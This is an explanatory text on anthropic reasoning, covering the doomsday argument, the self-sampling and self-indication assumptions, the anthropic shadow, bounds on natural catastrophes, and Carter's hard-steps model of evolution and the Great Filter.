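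Using both assumptions removes the doomsday effect entirely. Let $N$ be the total number of humans. SIA multiplies the prior by $N$, and your particular birth rank then has a probability of $1/N$:

$$P(N \mid \text{rank}) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N} \times N \times P_{\text{prior}}(N) = P_{\text{prior}}(N)$$

This holds for every $N$ large enough to include your rank. In the standard case, the odds of the small total against the large one change as follows:

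| Stage | SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| After counting your existence | 1:1 | 1:1000 |
| After counting your early rank | 1000:1 | 1:1 |

Dennis Dieks first made this objection in 1992, and Kopf and colleagues showed that the cancellation is exact. They compare a short road with few houses and a long road with many. If you pick a house at random from both roads together, it is probably on the long road. If you then learn that it is the third house from the north end of its road, the two roads become equally likely, because each road has one house in that position.

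Leslie was not persuaded, replying that we were never immaterial souls whose chances of getting a body rose with the number of bodies. Olum tries to show why this matters with a thought experiment that draws on a huge pool of volunteers. If a coin lands heads, the experimenter puts ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. If she picks people at random, being picked makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes the two equally likely again. But if she had decided to include you however the coin fell, being there is no evidence about the coin, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 99% likely.

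The doomsday argument treats us like the volunteer who was guaranteed a place. Olum objects that most of the thousand people cannot have had such a guarantee, since only ten would have been there if the coin had landed heads. Nothing in our situation suggests that humanity had to include us in particular.

He also uses a strange consequence of SSA that Bostrom had pointed out. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. We firmly resolve to colonise space if it explodes, and not otherwise. An explosion would lead to a vast future population and make us extraordinarily early humans, so SSA alone implies that an explosion is very unlikely. Our plan would seem to protect us from the star, even if the star has already exploded and the light has not yet reached us.

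### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA has an awkward consequence of its own. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković imagine that physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates that the evidence supports equally. Both describe a finite universe, but the second implies a trillion times as many observers. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

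Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories began with equal probability. But he suggests that we might assign lower priors to theories that propose larger universes, just as we trust larger promises less. Suppose a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today. You would probably refuse, and you would still refuse if he offered ten million, so you must find the larger promise less credible.

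Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes, and that simplicity in science means few independent assumptions rather than little matter. They also change the example so that both universes are the same size but one is a trillion times more densely populated, which makes a penalty for size irrelevant. The physicists' experiment, which has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, favours the sparse universe. The philosopher still gives that result only a one-in-a-million chance of being right and keeps betting against it.

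Olum could extend his penalty from size to the number of observers, but the penalty would then undo SIA. He could instead accept the philosopher's reasoning, as some philosophers do. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is better than SSA overall and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA but don't endorse the doomsday argument either. They think the argument is inconclusive because it depends on a choice of reference class that we are free to reject.

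### Who belongs in the reference class?

To apply SSA, we must first decide which observers to count. In Olum's example, a coin toss creates ten humans if it lands heads, and the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You find that you are human. The coin almost certainly landed heads if chimpanzees belong in your reference class, but the odds are even if they don't. We face the same choice about our descendants and the computers on Leslie's list. If conscious machines replaced us, we could count this as the end of the series or as its continuation.

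Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the problem is only apparent. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and ask how probable it is that someone with exactly her memories exists *and* that a random draw from all observers would select her. Alice's memories include her birth rank, $k$, so only one position in history could be hers. If $\epsilon$ is the tiny chance that the person in that position has all her other characteristics, the likelihood is

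$$P(\text{Alice exists and is selected}) = \epsilon \times \frac{1}{N} \qquad \text{for } N \ge k$$

This keeps the doomsday factor of $1/N$ and also avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem. When the question is only how many observers the universe contains, more observers give Alice more chances to exist but make the draw less likely to select her, and the two effects cancel.

To deal with the reference class, they use fractions. Suppose we widen the class from *Homo sapiens*, with $N_S$ members, to the whole genus *Homo*, with $N_H$. The likelihood becomes

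$$\frac{1}{N_H} = \frac{N_S}{N_H} \times \frac{1}{N_S}$$

The factor of $1/N_S$ remains, now multiplied by our species' share of the genus. So Alice's evidence bears on several questions. They conclude that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question.

That works if our species' share of the reference class doesn't depend on our total number, but it often will. Suppose the class also includes a vast number of aliens, and that this number doesn't depend on what happens to us. A thousandfold increase in the number of humans would then raise our share almost a thousandfold, and the two factors would nearly cancel, so the doomsday effect would appear only if we left the aliens out. Brewer and colleagues say that such quantities are usually connected in the prior, but this means that they have replaced the choice of reference class with a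 choice of prior.

They conclude that our birth rank "mildly" lowers the probability of a very large total number of humans. That word may be fair if we have strong independent evidence about the future, which can outweigh a factor of $1/N$. But in the standard case their formula favours the small total by a thousand to one. They also accept the argument in reverse. If Alice somehow learned that she was the last human, she should count this as evidence that few people had lived before her, although historical records would normally outweigh it.

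### Uncertainty about the true risk

Bostrom noticed that counting aliens as observers does not always block the doomsday argument. Suppose we don't know what fraction of intelligent species die young. If most last a long time, most observers live late in their species' history, and an early birth rank like ours is unusual. Our early rank is therefore evidence that many species die young, and that we may too.

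McCutcheon makes this the whole argument. He notes that in the 1983 paper, Carter used Bayes's rule only to compare general theories, never to compare the possible outcomes of a single chance event. So instead of comparing "we die early" with "we die late", McCutcheon compares theories about the fraction $x$ of human-like species that die early. He keeps the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion. Every species has 200 billion early members, so the share of all people who are early is

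$$\frac{200}{200x + 200{,}000(1-x)} = \frac{1}{1000 - 999x}$$

He multiplies the prior for each $x$ by this likelihood and then averages over $x$ to find our risk. If all values of $x$ are initially equally probable, the probability of early extinction rises from 0.5 to 0.86. A prior concentrated around the middle gives 0.66, and one concentrated at the extremes gives 0.97. The standard answer of 1000/1001, or about 0.999, follows only if we are certain that either all such species die early or none do.

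This calculation is McCutcheon's reconstruction. Carter never published one like it, and his own short statements are closer to the simple version. But McCutcheon's formula handles a case that the simple version gets wrong. If we knew that a fair coin decided whether each species died early, half of all species would die early whatever our birth rank, and the formula leaves our own risk at one half. Our rank can raise the estimate only to the extent that we are unsure of the true risk.

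## How is this reasoning used to estimate the risk of extinction?

Researchers have also applied Carter's rule to the record of past disasters, the date when the Earth formed, and the time evolution took to produce us, none of which involves birth rank. In each case they worry, as Dicke did about Dirac's numbers, that we might have seen the same evidence whichever hypothesis was true, because we would not be here to see anything else.

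### Catastrophes missing from the record

The simplest way to estimate the risk of a natural disaster is to count how often it has happened. For disasters that could kill everyone, this count may be misleading, because any that did would have left nobody to record them. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called these unobservable histories the *anthropic shadow*. The basic model comes from Ćirković's *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which uses the example of a supervolcanic eruption like the one at Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago.

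Suppose such an eruption happens in a given period with probability $P$, and humans survive it with probability $Q$. The period then passes quietly with probability $1-P$, brings an eruption that we survive with probability $PQ$, or brings a fatal one with probability $P(1-Q)$. Only the first two outcomes leave anyone to examine the rocks, so survivors find an eruption in their past with probability

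$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, this is 1/11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high, and Ćirković concluded that people who rely on the record will badly underestimate the danger. This ratio grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, so in his view we can learn nothing from the past about disasters that nobody could survive.

The formula is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. The formula starts from a known $P$ and predicts what survivors will find. We are in the opposite position, since we know what we found and want to estimate $P$. We also know that we survived, which is more likely if $P$ is small. For a record with no eruption, the probability of both facts together is

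$$\underbrace{(1-P+PQ)}_{\text{we survive}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1-P}{1-P+PQ}}_{\text{clean record, given survival}} = 1-P$$

This is the likelihood we would have used if we had never heard of selection effects.

A longer record shows how much the omission matters. Suppose we have survived eleven periods and find one eruption, with $Q = 0.1$ as before. We can compare Ćirković's value of $P = 1/2$ with the observed frequency, $P = 1/11$:

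| Probability of | if $P = 1/2$ | if $P = 1/11$ |
|---|---|---|
| surviving all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 |
| finding one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 |
| both | 0.00054 | 0.039 |

Taken alone, the second row favours the higher risk by about four to one, which is the effect Ćirković noticed. But the first row favours the lower risk by about 280 to one. Together they favour the observed frequency by about 72 to one, exactly the same ratio as if eruptions had never threatened anyone.

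Carter's mousetrap seems to support the opposite view, since a trap too small for rats can't provide evidence about them. Thomas answers with the example of a fishing net with six-inch holes. Catching only large fish with it is normally no evidence about small ones. But if we know that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Our survival is like the second case, because its probability depended on the risk we want to estimate. Carter himself had allowed facts about ourselves to count as evidence.

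Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human with the same records knows everything the Martian knows about eruptions. The human also knows "I am the one on Earth", but that is equally likely for every value of $P$.

This argument treats our own planet's survival as the evidence. In a universe with enough inhabited planets, some would have long histories however deadly eruptions were. If our reference class included only observers whose planets had lasted as long as ours, we could learn nothing from our survival about how deadly eruptions are, and the anthropic shadow would return. But that class is very narrow, and it is hard to see why we should choose it. If we also include observers on planets with shorter histories, the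 fact that we live this late is again evidence about the risk.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that selection reasoning works the same way for any set of things, whether or not they are observers. This supports Thomas's use of fish and coins as comparisons. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that only a world with life contains anyone to ask about it, but denies that we must therefore assume from the start that life exists. Its case for many histories depends on counting the existence of life as evidence.

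### Limits on natural catastrophes

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accepted that our survival is unreliable evidence and looked for better evidence. They were responding to fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might destroy the Earth by making a black hole or a lump of "strange" matter, or destroy far more by tipping empty space into a lower energy state. A safety report had argued that if such a disaster were possible, cosmic rays would already have caused it. Tegmark and Bostrom replied that observers always find themselves in places that have escaped destruction, even if the typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years.

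We can check the risk from black holes and strange matter by looking at other objects. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in the past 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay, the decay of empty space, is harder to check because it would spread at the speed of light, so we would see nothing before it reached us.

Here Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. Let $f(t)$ be the rate at which habitable planets form at time $t$ after the Big Bang, and let $\tau$ be the average time before a catastrophe strikes a given place. The chance that the place is still intact at time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$, so the formation dates that observers find for their own planets follow

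$$f_{\text{observed}}(t) \propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The time that observers take to evolve does not affect the estimate, because catastrophes during that time reduce the numbers of observers on early and late planets by the same factor. If catastrophes are frequent, almost all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. The probability that an observer's planet formed that late is below 5% if the average time between catastrophes, $\tau$, is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if it is less than 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate at no more than about one catastrophe per billion years, with 99.9% confidence. Since cosmic rays produce dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, the risk from accelerators is at most about one in a trillion per year.

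Thomas thinks the indirect approach was unnecessary. No vacuum decay has reached us in 13.7 billion years, and using that fact directly raises the 95% limit on $\tau$ from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. Anyone unsure about his argument can keep the 2.5-billion-year limit, which is already reassuring.

Neither figure covers disasters that would kill all humans but leave other life. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the natural risk to our species from the fact that it has lasted about 200,000 years. If the risk is a constant $\mu$ per year, the probability of lasting that long is $e^{-200{,}000\mu}$. This probability is about one in a million if the risk is one in 14,000 per year, and nearly 1 if the risk is one in 100 million per year. They took one in 14,000 per year, or about 0.7% per century, as an upper estimate.

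Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also tested the estimate for selection bias. A species may have to exist for a long time before it can study its own history, in which case any species that does so will find a long past. They tried several models of how long this takes, each time taking it as given that humans had reached that stage. In the most extreme case, humans reach it after exactly 200,000 years and have only just done so, so their past gives no information about $\mu$. Thomas objects that reaching the stage at all is evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes that evidence, the likelihood is the original one multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on $\mu$, so the estimate doesn't change.

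None of these limits applies to nuclear war, engineered diseases or other dangers that new technology creates. The calculations assume a constant risk, and humans faced none of these dangers for almost all of the 200,000 years. We could apply the same method to nuclear weapons alone, but we have survived alongside them for only about 80 years. That rules out only a risk above about 17% per year, by the same standard that gave one in 14,000. Accelerators are an exception because similar collisions have already happened many times in nature.

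### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, Carter used the timing of evolution to argue that civilisations are rare. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce us, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Carter found this match more striking than Dirac's because the two times agree to within a factor of about two. They have no obvious connection, since the first depends on how complicated living things are and the second on how weak gravity is.

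The time evolution typically needs to produce observers could be much shorter than the Sun's life, much longer, or about the same. Carter set aside the last option as an unlikely coincidence. If the typical time were much shorter, we should have appeared when the Sun was young. If it is much longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them before their star dies. Those observers will usually appear after much of their star's life has passed, as we did.

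Carter supposed that evolution must pass through $n$ *hard steps*, each with an expected waiting time longer than $T$, the time a planet stays habitable.

1. A step that occurs at a constant rate $\lambda$ has happened by time $t$ with probability $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when $\lambda t$ is small.
2. All $n$ steps have happened by then with probability of about $(\lambda t)^n$.
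3. Among the planets that succeed before $T$, the fraction that have succeeded by time $t$ is $(t/T)^n$.
4. The average time of success is therefore $nT/(n+1)$, which leaves $T/(n+1)$ of the habitable period still to come.

*Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that the steps must happen in sequence, which makes success less likely than in Carter's formula. Requiring this order multiplies the probability in step 2 by a constant but does not change the power of $t$, so the timing is unaffected.

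If there is one hard step, half of all successful planets finish in the first half of the habitable period. With two steps, a quarter do, and with six, fewer than 2% do. We seem to have arrived about halfway through the Sun's life, so Carter inferred that there were only one or two hard steps. He suggested that these were the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. The small number surprised him, because the fossil record seems to show a long series of difficult advances. He guessed that many of them, such as the placenta, were improbable but unnecessary, and that civilisation could have arisen by other routes.

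The chance of success on any one planet is about $(\lambda T)^n$, which can be extremely small. If there were a single step with an expected wait of ten billion times $T$, we would probably be alone in the galaxy. But if the expected wait were ten times $T$, about one planet in ten would succeed. We can't tell from the timing which is closer to the truth, because $\lambda$ cancelled out in step 3. Carter's argument supports the claim that some steps were hard, but the claim that civilisations are "exceedingly rare" needs a further assumption about how hard those steps were.

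### From two steps to six

Carter had allowed in 1983 that the Earth might become uninhabitable long before the Sun burned out. Climate models later suggested that the brightening Sun will make it too hot in about a billion years. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, therefore reduced $T$ from 10 billion years to about 6 billion. The table gives the expected time remaining, in billions of years:

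| Hard steps, $n$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| *Estimated time left* | *about 5* | *about 1* |

He now put the number between four and eight. He preferred five if all our evolution took place on Earth, or six if life began on Mars and travelled here.

The model also predicts that hard steps will be evenly spaced on average, with gaps of $T/(n+1)$, or about 0.9 billion years for six steps. Carter's candidates after the origin of life were photosynthetic bacteria (about 3.5 billion years ago), complex cells (at least 1.8 and perhaps 2.5), sexual reproduction (1.2), large animals (0.6) and humans. The average gap between them is about 0.8 billion years. This is a reasonable fit but weak evidence for the model, which allows random variation about as large as the gaps.

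Life seems to have begun within about half a billion years of the Earth's formation. In a six-step history, the first step should come early even if it is hard, so this early start is not strong evidence that the origin of life was easy. Brewer and colleagues also discuss a formula that accounts for life having to begin before we could observe it. Under that formula, the early date supports the best-fitting rate of origin only about three times as strongly as a rate close to zero.

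### What an empty sky tells us

Hard steps matter for extinction because of a puzzle usually credited to the physicist Enrico Fermi. Even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, yet we see no sign that anyone has done so. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that something, which he called the *Great Filter*, must nearly always stop lifeless matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. He listed nine steps on the way to such a civilisation, of which eight are in our past and the ninth is the spread itself.

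If evolution hardly ever gets as far as us, we will see no sign of other civilisations whether or not they tend to destroy themselves, so their apparent absence is no evidence about our own future. If no step leading to us was hard, many civilisations should have reached our stage, and the lack of any sign of them suggests that something stops them afterwards. By this logic, fossils on Mars would be bad news, because they would suggest that life starts easily. That inference requires life to have started separately on Mars and Earth. In Carter's six-step version it did not, so Martian fossils could be related to life on Earth.

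*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code, one of Carter's original candidates, together with symbolic language in connection with the Great Filter.

### Were there any hard steps?

Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009), in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, doubt that Carter's coincidence needs explaining, because unrelated numbers often match. The physicist James Peebles noticed, for example, that his own body gave off about as much energy per kilogram as the brightest possible star. They also reject the assumption that evolution has a fixed amount of time and becomes steadily more likely to succeed. A nearby stellar explosion or a worldwide ice age could wipe out complex life, so that it would have to evolve again. The two times may also be connected, as the astrophysicist Mario Livio had suggested, because a star's ultraviolet light affects how quickly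 a planet builds up the oxygen and ozone that life on land needs. These objections weaken the $t^n$ law but don't show that intelligent life is common, which Ćirković and colleagues say is still an open question.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer a more detailed alternative in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that there were no hard steps, and that each major advance came fairly soon after the Earth became suitable for it. In their view, humans appeared late because the planet took billions of years to develop an environment we could live in.

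Supporters of hard steps usually point out that the main candidates, such as complex cells, each seem to have evolved only once. Mills and colleagues give three other ways this could happen:

- Other lineages may have made the same advance and died out without a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did so. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago we would almost certainly have missed them.
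- The first group to make an advance may have taken all the available resources and kept later ones out.
- An advance may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and photosynthesis then filled the air with it.

These possibilities show that an event can be unique without being improbable, but not that the events were probable. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-step model. Carter's own argument relied on timing, whereas Barrow and Tipler introduced the rule that a hard step must be unique. Still, according to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the criticism has reduced the impact of "Grabby Aliens", a 2021 model by Hanson and others that relies on a disputed assumption about how evolution proceeds.

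Carter had considered the environmental explanation in 2007. Large animals need plenty of oxygen, which the air has contained for only about the last billion years. If something outside biology delayed the rise in oxygen, the window for animals like us is about 2 billion years long and we are halfway through it, which brings the estimate back to one or two hard steps. Carter thought it more likely that living things had caused the rise by burying carbon, and that the delay was part of the hard-step sequence.

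The environmental explanation also doesn't explain why, if the Earth needed about 4 billion years to become suitable for animals, this was slightly less than the time available before the Sun would make it uninhabitable. One possible answer is that most planets take much longer and become uninhabitable first. Observers would then be rare even though no biological step was improbable, and the empty sky would again not be evidence about whether civilisations destroy themselves.
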